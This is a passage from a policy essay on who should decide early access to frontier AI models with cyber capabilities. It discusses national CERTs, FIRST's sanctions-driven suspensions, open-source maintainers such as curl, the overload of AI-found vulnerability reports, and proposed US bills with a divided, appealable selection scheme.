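The best-known complaint is about Britain, which put its national team, the NCSC, inside the intelligence services. Droz says this "wasn't a very smart move", because GCHQ, the agency it belonged to, had hacked the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, and people asked why they should talk to it. He remembers the hack as only a few weeks old at the time, but leaked documents had revealed it in 2013, three years before the NCSC opened. If anything, that makes the damage to trust look longer-lasting.

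The NCSC does, however, disclose flaws that would be valuable to an intelligence agency. In 2019 it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, which could have let a malicious program spread between older Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. One disclosure can't show how many flaws GCHQ keeps secret, but it does show that a team inside a spy agency can sometimes win the argument for disclosure. GCHQ has also published its process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and made the head of the NCSC chair of the committee that oversees that process.

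Supporters of the British model also argue that a team outside GCHQ would hear of threats later, whereas a GCHQ analyst working nearby can pass on a warning the same day. Spy agencies can train and keep specialists whom a small civilian office would struggle to hire. The heavy staff cuts at CISA suggest that a cyber agency without a powerful protector is vulnerable.

Placing a response team outside the intelligence services does not guarantee good behaviour either, because who funds the team can matter as much as where it sits. In the first half of 2014, somebody ran computers inside Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, and exploited a weakness to unmask some users. Two researchers from Carnegie Mellon's CERT, the original response team, had planned a conference talk that summer on unmasking Tor users but withdrew it. In 2016 a federal judge wrote that their institute had identified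 a criminal suspect's internet address during research on Tor funded by the Defense Department. Police had obtained the address by subpoena. So researchers at a university response team exploited a flaw against real people, and Tor's developers had to find and stop the attack themselves.

Britain, Canada and Australia all moved their national teams from civilian departments into signals agencies between 2016 and 2018. Comparing how many flaws foreigners reported to them before and after the moves should give better evidence than these anecdotes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. For now, the main objection to placing a selecting body inside an intelligence agency is that applicants may distrust it. That is still a serious objection, because applicants who distrust the team will leave out the weaknesses that would justify early access.

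### Suspended from a neutral forum

If national teams answer to governments, perhaps their international forum, FIRST, could choose who gets early access instead. Its membership is broad enough, having grown from 492 teams in 92 countries in 2019 to more than 820 teams in more than 110 countries, including Chinese teams. But it has twice had to suspend members because of government sanctions.

The US Commerce Department put the Chinese equipment maker Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019. FIRST suspended the company that September, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) listed the suspension among the continuing effects of the blacklisting. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that FIRST acted on legal advice and said it regretted the decision. Huawei lost access to groups where members discuss threats and to an automated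 system for sharing malware information. The suspension did not benefit Huawei's customers, who include telephone companies in dozens of countries.

American officials had not meant to stop all such contact. A temporary licence issued in May 2019 allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019). Evidently this did not convince FIRST's lawyers that ordinary membership was safe. A narrow exemption can permit a single message but not the friendly, open-ended conversation that response teams rely on.

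In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. CovertAction Magazine, a strongly partisan outlet, names the Russian central bank's team and the Russian Computer Incident Response Center among them. Kaspersky (2022) announced that FIRST had also suspended its team for industrial systems, and complained that the decision undermined the principle of trust between experts. Kaspersky had an obvious interest, but Droz, speaking for FIRST, was nearly as unhappy. He compared incident responders to medical supplies, which countries don't normally sanction. He also argued that Kaspersky was the only serious antivirus company that investigated hacking by the US government, so cutting it off would leave others unaware of some attacks.

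Sanctions also kept DigiNotar's Iranian victims out of discussions in 2011. Droz says most Western teams would have run into legal trouble for talking to them.

FIRST did not choose these disputes. A forum incorporated outside the United States would have had slightly more freedom, but its American members would still have had to obey American law. That constraint is tighter for AI models, because the strongest ones belong to American companies. A neutral forum in Geneva could rank an Iranian hospital or a Chinese router maker first, but American law would still forbid the developer to serve it. Selection by response teams could change only the order among defenders whom the US government permits.

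### Thousands of applicants

Response teams received AI access in 2026, but none appears to have allocated it to anyone else. CERT Polska and the EU's team have used models to find flaws in other people's software. CERT-In got Mythos only in November, about five months after India appeared on a reported list of admitted countries. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes ministry sources who promised a slow start because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". A team still learning what the model does is not ready to judge who else should have it.

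Staffing is the next difficulty. If 5,000 organisations in one country applied and each check took two working days, the team would need about 45 people for a year, not counting the work of handling complaints and rechecks. FIRST's own process is far slower. Its membership grew by about 330 teams over several years, whereas Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in one announcement. Seven months of vetting could use up most of the head start that early access gives defenders.

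Response teams are also short of money. ENISA, which supports the network of European national teams, had a budget of about €25 million a year in the mid-2020s, a small fraction of the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI has offered defenders. In April 2025 the contract that pays for the world's main catalogue of known software flaws came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. A developer could pay a team to do the vetting, but the team would then depend financially on the company whose favouritism it was supposed to correct.

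Few teams have a suitable mandate either. The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name a response team as a trusted intermediary between people who find security flaws and the makers who fix them. This mandate is clearer legal authority than any American body has for choosing trusted partners, and would be a sensible place to start. But it covers passing on information about flaws, not deciding who gets access to a commercial product, so a legislature would have to extend it.

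A CERT could also be sued over the organisations it vouches for. If an employee of a testing firm it recommended used the model to rob a bank, the bank may sue everyone involved. A developer can make its customers promise to cover its losses, and might want the same promise from a CERT that recommends them. American federal agencies generally can't make open-ended promises like this, and a university or small nonprofit would be unwise to. Unless the law protected the CERT, its lawyers would probably advise it to vouch only for organisations it already knew.

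## Who speaks for open-source software

A response team that vouches only for organisations it knows could not vouch for curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) roughly estimates that curl has 30 billion installations, in products including cars, phones, printers and medical devices. Yet curl is "not a legal entity or a formal organization of any kind". It consists of some people who work on the code, a few mailing lists and a website, and has no host foundation or corporate owner.

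Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, is luckier than most maintainers because a software company, wolfSSL, pays him to work on it full-time. Curl was his hobby for its first 23 years. Many maintainers of widely used code work unpaid in the evenings, with no budget and no colleagues. An early-access scheme that admits only organisations will either miss these people or let someone else represent them.

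### Who could stand in

| Candidate | What it is for | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Hosting shared projects such as Linux and Kubernetes | Mostly its corporate members | Corporate dues, sponsors, events |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation | Improving security practice across open source | Mostly its highest-paying members | Corporate dues and grants |
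| Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund | Grants for security work on critical projects | No election | AI, cloud and financial companies |
| Apache Software Foundation | Supporting its own projects, such as the Apache web server | Individual members | Sponsors and donors |
| Python Software Foundation | Looking after the Python language and its package index | Individual members | Sponsors, donors, a conference |
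| Large corporate users | Their own products | Shareholders | Customers |
| GitHub | Hosting code | Microsoft, its owner | Customers |
| "Steward" under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Long-term support for particular open-source products | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation |

The Linux Foundation is the obvious candidate to speak for open-source software, and Anthropic made it a launch partner in Project Glasswing. But it is a trade association, and the companies that pay the highest dues each appoint a director. Individual members elected two directors until the foundation ended that right in 2016. The Alpha-Omega fund lists its backers as Anthropic, AWS, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the fund has treated them leniently, but it would be awkward for it to complain publicly that Anthropic or OpenAI was treating maintainers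 badly.

The Apache Software Foundation has a better claim to speak for programmers. Its members are individuals whom existing members elect for their work, and its sponsors get no vote. However, it can speak only for Apache projects, and the Python Software Foundation has a similar limit, so neither has standing to represent a project outside both foundations, such as curl.

Large corporate users have a strong interest in safe code but may know little about the people who write it. Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, says that Apple has never sponsored the project or bought support, and has barely communicated with it. Apple got Mythos Preview at Glasswing's launch, so it could have scanned curl's code, but it didn't know enough to say what curl's maintainers needed.

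GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can see who has permission to change a project's code. That would help a selecting body confirm that an applicant is a maintainer, but it doesn't give Microsoft the authority to speak for the projects GitHub hosts.

The EU's "open-source software steward" is the only candidate that legislators created. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), stewards must keep a cybersecurity policy, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and cooperate with regulators, but they are exempt from penalties. A steward has to be an organisation with its own legal identity, so curl can't be its own steward. The law also doesn't give maintainers a vote on who the steward of their software is.

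### What maintainers were offered in 2026

The money came mostly from AI and cloud companies. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from seven of them, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. Project Glasswing added $2.5 million for those two bodies and $1.5 million for Apache in April. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), the Linux Foundation's chief executive, wrote on its behalf that the project was designed to give maintainers the tools for free, because the best security capabilities had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets.

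Alpha-Omega contacted Stenberg, who accepted the offer and signed an agreement, but weeks passed without access. Stenberg's *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) recounts that he heard of a hiccup and a delay, and that somebody who already had the model eventually offered to scan curl and send him a report. The scan found one real vulnerability, of low severity. The blog post *on curl and mythos* (2026) called the missing access "wild", but Stenberg wrote, "To me, the distinction isn't that important", since he wouldn't have had much time to explore the model anyway.

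Maintainers who were not invited could apply for other support. Alpha-Omega takes grant applications in quarterly rounds of 12 weeks, according to its *How to Apply*. Anthropic offers up to 10,000 individuals a free six-month subscription to Claude Ultra. Applicants sign in with a GitHub account and explain in up to 500 words why they qualify. The offer, set out in Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, does not include Mythos or looser safeguards. Maintainers who want those have to go through the same vetting as any other security researcher.

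OpenAI sent some of its help through specialists. It named four security firms, including Semgrep and Trail of Bits, as the first recipients of its $10 million in cybersecurity credits, and invited other teams with a record of fixing open-source flaws to apply.

### "High volume, high quality"

While these offers were going out, maintainers were receiving more security reports than they could read. At the start of the year, Stenberg had ended curl's cash rewards for reporting flaws because so many reports were AI-written nonsense. By spring the nonsense had nearly stopped, but the reports that replaced it were harder to deal with because most described real problems.

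Other projects had the same experience. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that messages to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to about 70. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF said the reports changed from junk to real findings in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders their new models. Early access for some defenders therefore probably made more work for others who had no say in it.

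Maintainers have too much to read whether or not the AI-generated junk has gone, and not everyone agrees that it has. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey which found that slop hits large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

A security report takes much longer to assess than to produce. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) estimates that assessing each report takes hours to days, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. He also quoted an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, that an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and that reviewing the scan's 3,560 findings would cost $128,000.

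Few of the flaws that Anthropic's models find are known to have been fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as the company knew, fixed 629, or about one in eight of those reported. Some of the others had been reported only recently, and a few may not have needed a fix. But outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so false alarms explain only a small part of the gap between reports and fixes.

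Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They spent the month on features, documentation and holidays, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The reports kept coming afterwards. On 26 October, curl began handling all but the serious ones in public so that more people could help, even though attackers can read them too.

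### Access through foundations

The first way to allocate early access is to give it to a foundation, which then passes it on. A foundation can sign a contract, verify people's identities and take responsibility for an account, while the curl project can't do any of these. A foundation can also contact people who aren't members, as Alpha-Omega did when it approached Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer.

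The same episode is the best evidence against relying on this rule. Stenberg had a signed agreement but still didn't get the model, and he had no obvious way to make anyone deliver it. It is unclear from the public account whether Alpha-Omega or Anthropic caused the delay. If this can happen to one of the world's best-known maintainers, someone with a small library and no audience could wait much longer without anyone noticing.

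Foundations also have to decide which projects matter. According to an apparently older description on its site, Alpha-Omega chose critical projects by combining expert opinion with data, including a Harvard study of widely used open-source code. The method is sensible, but a maintainer who disagreed with the result would be arguing with an organization whose leaders were not elected by maintainers.

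### Direct access by measured dependence

The second rule offers access, without involving the foundation, to anyone who maintains software that enough other software depends on. Anthropic already uses this approach for its free subscriptions. A maintainer can qualify with 500 dependent code repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 downloads a month. They can also qualify with a score of at least 0.4 on OpenSSF's criticality scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines signs such as how many people contribute to a project and how often others mention it. A maintainer can check most of these figures without knowing anybody at a foundation.

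Curl shows how rough the measurements are. Most developers who include it in their programs never tell the project, so Stenberg looks for mentions in licence notices and manuals, and one popular app adding or dropping curl can shift his estimate by billions. Package registries miss many of these copies. Curl would still qualify, because Anthropic also accepts projects with 20 outside contributors in a year, and 43 people wrote code for a single curl release this summer. A library with as many users as curl but only one author could fail that test, though the author could ask Anthropic for an exception.

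Counting also doesn't measure whether a maintainer is trustworthy. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression library that many versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the library's overworked volunteer maintainer, and had become a co-maintainer before planting the back door. A rule that gave every maintainer of an important library access to a model that writes exploits would have included Jia Tan, whose GitHub account would also have met Anthropic's requirement of being at least two years old.

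So somebody still has to use judgement, and Anthropic keeps nearly all of that discretion in its programme. Meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee acceptance, decisions are final, and the company doesn't notify applicants it rejects. This hardly matters for a free subscription, but it would be a poor way to allocate a model that attackers might soon have as well.

### Patches without the model

Under the third rule, maintainers receive what the model finds, preferably with a fix, but don't get access to the model itself. No one has to vet thousands of volunteers, some of whom use pseudonyms, and maintainers with no spare time don't have to learn a new tool.

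On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used a new service called OSS Scanner to report a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading files to that server. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. The project has rated only a few flaws as high severity since 2021, including this one.

Curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner and on 5 November received an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not problems, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Handling 45 reports at half a day each would take one person more than four weeks. Many came with suggested patches, but the team usually had to work out the fix itself. Stenberg wrote that curl might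 reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Better-prepared reports can reduce that burden. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June to do similar work on a larger scale. Its director, Perron (2026), promised in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites would by default check findings, merge duplicates and have a patch ready before disclosing anything.

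But whoever sends the patches also chooses which projects get them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* considers how many others depend on a project and how exposed it is to attack, much as the second rule would. It is also meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports. This avoids burdening exhausted volunteers with more reports, but it makes the service least suited to the projects in most trouble.

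### Needing the model, or needing help with what others find

Having a model doesn't guarantee being able to use its results. Quincy Castro, security chief at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with frontier models had come to the company because they had found flaws they were "not equipped to fix". The banks lacked people who knew the code, whereas curl has such people but they are short of time.

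Maintainers do have some reasons to want their own model. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a fix, many researchers use AI to look for mistakes in it or similar flaws nearby. A maintainer with an equally good model could do this before the announcement. Speed matters more than it used to because, as Anil Madhavapeddy argues, AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack (reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Christian Grobmeier, who helps maintain Log4j, said that "our AI has to be better than the attacking AI" (quoted in GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*).

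For curl, the sensible arrangement would be to provide checked reports with patches by default, and to give the model to any core maintainer who asks for it and passes an identity check. Stenberg could then decline the model and still get the reports and patches, while Grobmeier could have access to it. The help also has to include people's time. The security company Aisle found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, and its staff wrote several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg has only praise for that work, and credits for using a model can't replace it, as TNW has also argued.

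Some important packages have no active maintainer to ask. Akrites has promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical ones, which is probably better than leaving them broken. Its founding backers are technology, telecoms, security and financial companies, plus the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language. They may repair abandoned code well, but they will also decide which of it is critical, with nobody from those projects there to disagree.

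## Dividing the decision and making it reviewable

Most defenders who are denied early access have little recourse, because the body that turned them down is usually the only one that can reverse the decision. Similarly, when a group of companies decides that an abandoned code library isn't critical, nobody from the project is there to object. One remedy is to divide the eligibility decision among several bodies, so that none makes all of it and at least one can overrule the rest.

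| Body | Who authorised it? | What does it know? | What does it stand to gain? | What reasons must it publish? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Nobody outside the company | Its models and how people use them | Customers and an edge over competitors | None, though it publishes many criteria | Usually only the developer |
| US security agencies | The president, but no statute on access | Current threats | Some flaws staying open; favours for allies | None | In practice, nobody a defender can reach |
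| List set by law | A legislature, at best | Which services matter, but little about AI | Little, though lobbyists gain | The text of the law, unless the list is secret | The legislature, and sometimes a court |
| Industry body | Its members | Its sector and shared suppliers | An advantage for members | None, though antitrust law rewards openness | Its board, or a court in an antitrust case |
| National CERT | Usually a government, for other work | Flaws, vendors and incidents | Little money, but it may serve a parent agency | Varies by country | Its ministry, and sometimes a court |

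A legislature's list can have the best mandate but reflects the least knowledge of AI, while developers have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Hardly any of the candidates must give reasons or answer to an outside reviewer. Those gaps are the easiest to fill because a law can require any candidate to explain its decisions and allow appeals, whereas it can't remove an intelligence agency's interest in spying.

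### What reformers have asked for

The most detailed demands concern the US framework for covered frontier models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who decides which organisations get access and by what criteria, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but wants every review to end in one of a few fixed outcomes, with written reasons tied to published standards. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Developers could appeal decisions to a different government authority. Reviewers who failed to report to the public would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the whole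 question back to Congress.

In August De Mooy said that roughly 100 organisations had been approved and called the list "industrial policy without accountability". The proposed appeal, however, is for developers, so a hospital left off the list could read the criteria but would have no right to a hearing.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. In return, whatever legal power the president uses, Conner wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An override would be hard to use because, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress also seems unlikely to vote on whether one water company should have a model.

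Mark and Scher (2025) derive similar safeguards from constitutional law in *Governing AI R&D*. The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of "prior restraints", rules under which people need official permission before they speak. The Supreme Court has never decided whether AI models or their output count as speech. If they do, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases as long as it has clear standards, reaches decisions promptly, gives applicants access to a court and requires the government to justify each refusal. One precedent they cite, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Courts might not insist on these safeguards if they thought a licensing system was neutral about what the models say.

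The paper proposes these safeguards for releasing models, but they would also work well for choosing who gets to use them. However, they would bind only the government, and the First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from denying its critics access.

### What the bills would do

One clause in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide the decision among Congress, CISA, and AI developers. Large developers would have to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to models with cyber capabilities. Congress would require that the software be widely used and that the maintainer need the help, be able to use it, and be based in the United States. CISA would decide which software is critical and which models the clause covers. The developer could impose "reasonable controls".

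Cybersecurity Dive thought the clause could significantly improve open-source security. It would give maintainers a legal claim to a model, which no existing programme does. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, couldn't apply because he lives in Sweden. The draft leaves application procedures to CISA, so whether applicants could appeal quickly would probably depend on the agency's rules. Much of the early opposition was to the draft overriding state AI laws, rather than to its access provisions. The override would last three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

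On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers open-source maintainers, so the bill omits the draft's clause on them, which was the closest thing to an eligibility rule.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the government could use it to cut off some defenders and not others. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and get a decision within 30 days. The secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that it was adequate.

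These are real limits, but they might come too late. Courts could not review an order while it was provisional, except on constitutional claims. The shutdown of Anthropic's models this summer lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill the government could have imposed the same shutdown and lifted it before a judge saw the case. Only the developer could ask for the hearing, so a security firm that lost access would depend on the developer's willingness to contest the order.

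The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to suspend any user whom they or the homeland security secretary considered a risk. After certain serious incidents, the secretary could order such a suspension. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would be considered denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The developer could also go to an appeals court. Users would get notice where practicable, but the bill gives them no right to appeal.

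PYMNTS describes another bill that would make AI companies report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst ones. These reports might help Congress notice that an approved user had misused a model, but they wouldn't help a defender who never got access.

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July and lists no further action as of September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027.

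### A scheme with four parts

All these proposals protect developers better than they protect defenders. A law that gave defenders a hearing might divide the work like this:

- **The legislature** lists the categories of defender that can apply, such as software makers, operators of essential services, and the firms that test or protect them. It also lists the only allowable grounds for refusal.
- **An independent panel** ranks the applicants by published criteria, including how many people depend on them and how badly those people would suffer from an attack. Its members can't work for AI developers or security companies.
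- **The developer** checks each applicant's identity and account security, monitors how it uses the model, and can suspend it immediately.
- **A separate reviewer** hears appeals and can overrule the developer, the panel or a government agency.

Security agencies could object to an applicant, but they would have to show the reviewer their evidence. The law should also say that a defender who meets the criteria "shall" get access, because American courts are much more likely to require a fair hearing when officials deny someone a legal entitlement than when they deny a benefit they were free to refuse.

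Independence would be difficult to secure in the United States, where Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it harder for Congress to protect officials from being fired by the president. Federal judges would be safer reviewers than an appointed board because the president can't fire them, and some already handle secret evidence. Panel members would still be vulnerable to dismissal, which is another reason to let the reviewer overrule the panel.

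A hypothetical firm of 40 people tests hospitals' defences, and its founder has publicly attacked the administration's cyber policy. It applies on day 1. By day 5 the developer has confirmed the firm's identity and checked its accounts, and a security agency has objected that the firm is untrustworthy. By day 10 the panel has ranked it above most other testing firms because it works for 60 hospitals, but the objection blocks full access. The firm receives a letter with the agency's name, the ground for refusal and a summary of any evidence that isn't secret.

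The firm appeals on day 14, and the reviewer has until day 28 to decide. The reviewer sees the agency's whole file and its decisions on similar firms, and the agency has to prove its case. If the file contains little except the founder's articles, the reviewer orders the developer to admit the firm. If it shows that an employee has been passing hospital data to a foreign intelligence service, the refusal stands. The firm may then learn only that the evidence was secret, and an innocent founder would naturally suspect politics, even though someone outside the agency had checked the evidence.

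If the agency had sole control, the firm would probably never get a letter. Officials could leave it off the list, and every developer that followed the list would turn the firm away.

This firm might do better if a developer alone decided than under the divided scheme. The developer has no quarrel with the founder, so it might give the firm access. The firm's chances would be worse if it had criticised the developer, or if the developer wanted to stay on good terms with the White House. The developer could then refuse it without giving reasons and leave it with nowhere to appeal, although the firm could still try another developer. An outside reviewer matters most to applicants whom the selecting body has some reason to dislike.

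Developers could set up part of this scheme without waiting for Congress. In 2020 Meta's Oversight Board began hearing appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board takes up only a tiny share of the appeals it receives, and its rules have allowed 90 days for an ordinary case. An access board would need to be much quicker, and it couldn't overrule the government.

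### Speed against review

A 28-day wait for a fair hearing is more than twice as long as OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6, which lasted only 12 days. If the hospital testers had applied on the first day, they would have won their appeal more than two weeks after the administration cleared the model for everyone. The wait seems more tolerable compared with the eight months by which Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones, since it is about a ninth of that time.

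Vetting defenders between releases would let most appeals finish before the next early-access period begins. An approved firm could keep its place for a year, subject to monitoring, and get each new model on the first day of early access.

The reviewer would still need enough staff. If 5,000 organisations applied, the scheme rejected a tenth of them and half of those appealed, there would be 250 appeals. If each appeal took one person three working days, about 36 people could clear them in a month, but six people would need half a year. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and these appeals would be too slow if the reviewer were understaffed.

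Provisional admission would reduce the harm of waiting, but its value depends on which version of the model the applicant gets. Provisional access to OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, would barely help a firm with advanced security work, but provisional access to Daybreak Red could give a spy several weeks with the stronger model.

An applicant's access during a dispute should depend on what the dispute is about. A water company that is only contesting its rank should get the full version while it waits, because nobody doubts its honesty. An applicant whom an agency suspects of working for a hostile state should get the restricted version or nothing. Agencies might then describe every objection as a matter of trust, so the reviewer should be able to reject a poorly supported claim within a day or two.

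Existing proposals differ on what should happen when officials miss a deadline. De Mooy would let the developer go ahead, and orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse, but under the AI Kill Switch Act a lack of response counts as a refusal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the June order sets no deadlines for the government's responses.

An agency's objection to an applicant's early access should expire if the agency doesn't justify it by a deadline. Otherwise, delay would be the easiest way for the agency to keep out a critic. A hostile government could exploit the deadline by flooding the agency with applications, so the reviewer should be able to grant a short extension. If a developer doesn't check an applicant's identity in time, fining the developer would be safer than automatically admitting someone who may be an impostor.

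Appeals also don't help defenders who never apply or who don't suspect that anything went wrong. An auditor could look for these defenders afterwards by comparing refusals with admissions to see whether similar firms got similar treatment. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed "independent verification organisations", which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and would be immune from most lawsuits over the models they assess. That immunity would also address one of the worries that might keep a CERT from vouching for defenders. But these organisations would examine how developers manage risk, not whom they admit, and each developer would hire its own.

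An audit is mainly useful as a deterrent, because officials and developers would know that someone would later compare their refusals. It can't make up for the months a hospital has already gone without access.

### Leaks, blame and borders

Each extra body gives hackers another place to steal a list of hospitals and their weaknesses. Wilson Sonsini already warns companies hoping to become trusted partners that the government may ask them for sensitive information. The divided scheme could limit the damage by giving each body only what it needs. The panel needs to know how many people a hospital serves, but not whether anyone reads its security alerts at night. Only the reviewer would see a full file, and only after an appeal.

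The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt from public-records laws the confidential information that companies submit. Applicants for early access deserve similar protection. But if the exemption also covered the reasons for decisions, the scheme would be as secret as the current partner list.

Dividing the decision could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If an approved firm used the model to rob a bank, the panel could say it had only ranked the firm, and the developer could say it had only checked the firm's identity. Today the White House and the developers can refer complaints about the partner list to each other. A divided scheme would improve on this only if each ground for refusal were assigned to a single body, which had to sign any refusal letter based on it. One office should also report on the overall results, such as how many small hospitals got access, because most of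 those hospitals could be left out even if each body did its own part properly.

Foreign defenders are the hardest problem. Congress can tell American developers what to do, but it answers to American voters. The open-source clause in the House draft protects software used worldwide but excludes maintainers who live abroad. A European law could create categories and appeals for European defenders, but it couldn't require the US government to allow the export.

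An American scheme could reserve some places for foreign defenders nominated by their national CERTs and let them appeal on the same terms as everyone else. But if the Commerce Department had barred the model from leaving the country, the reviewer could not help a maintainer in Sweden unless Congress had also given it power over export controls.
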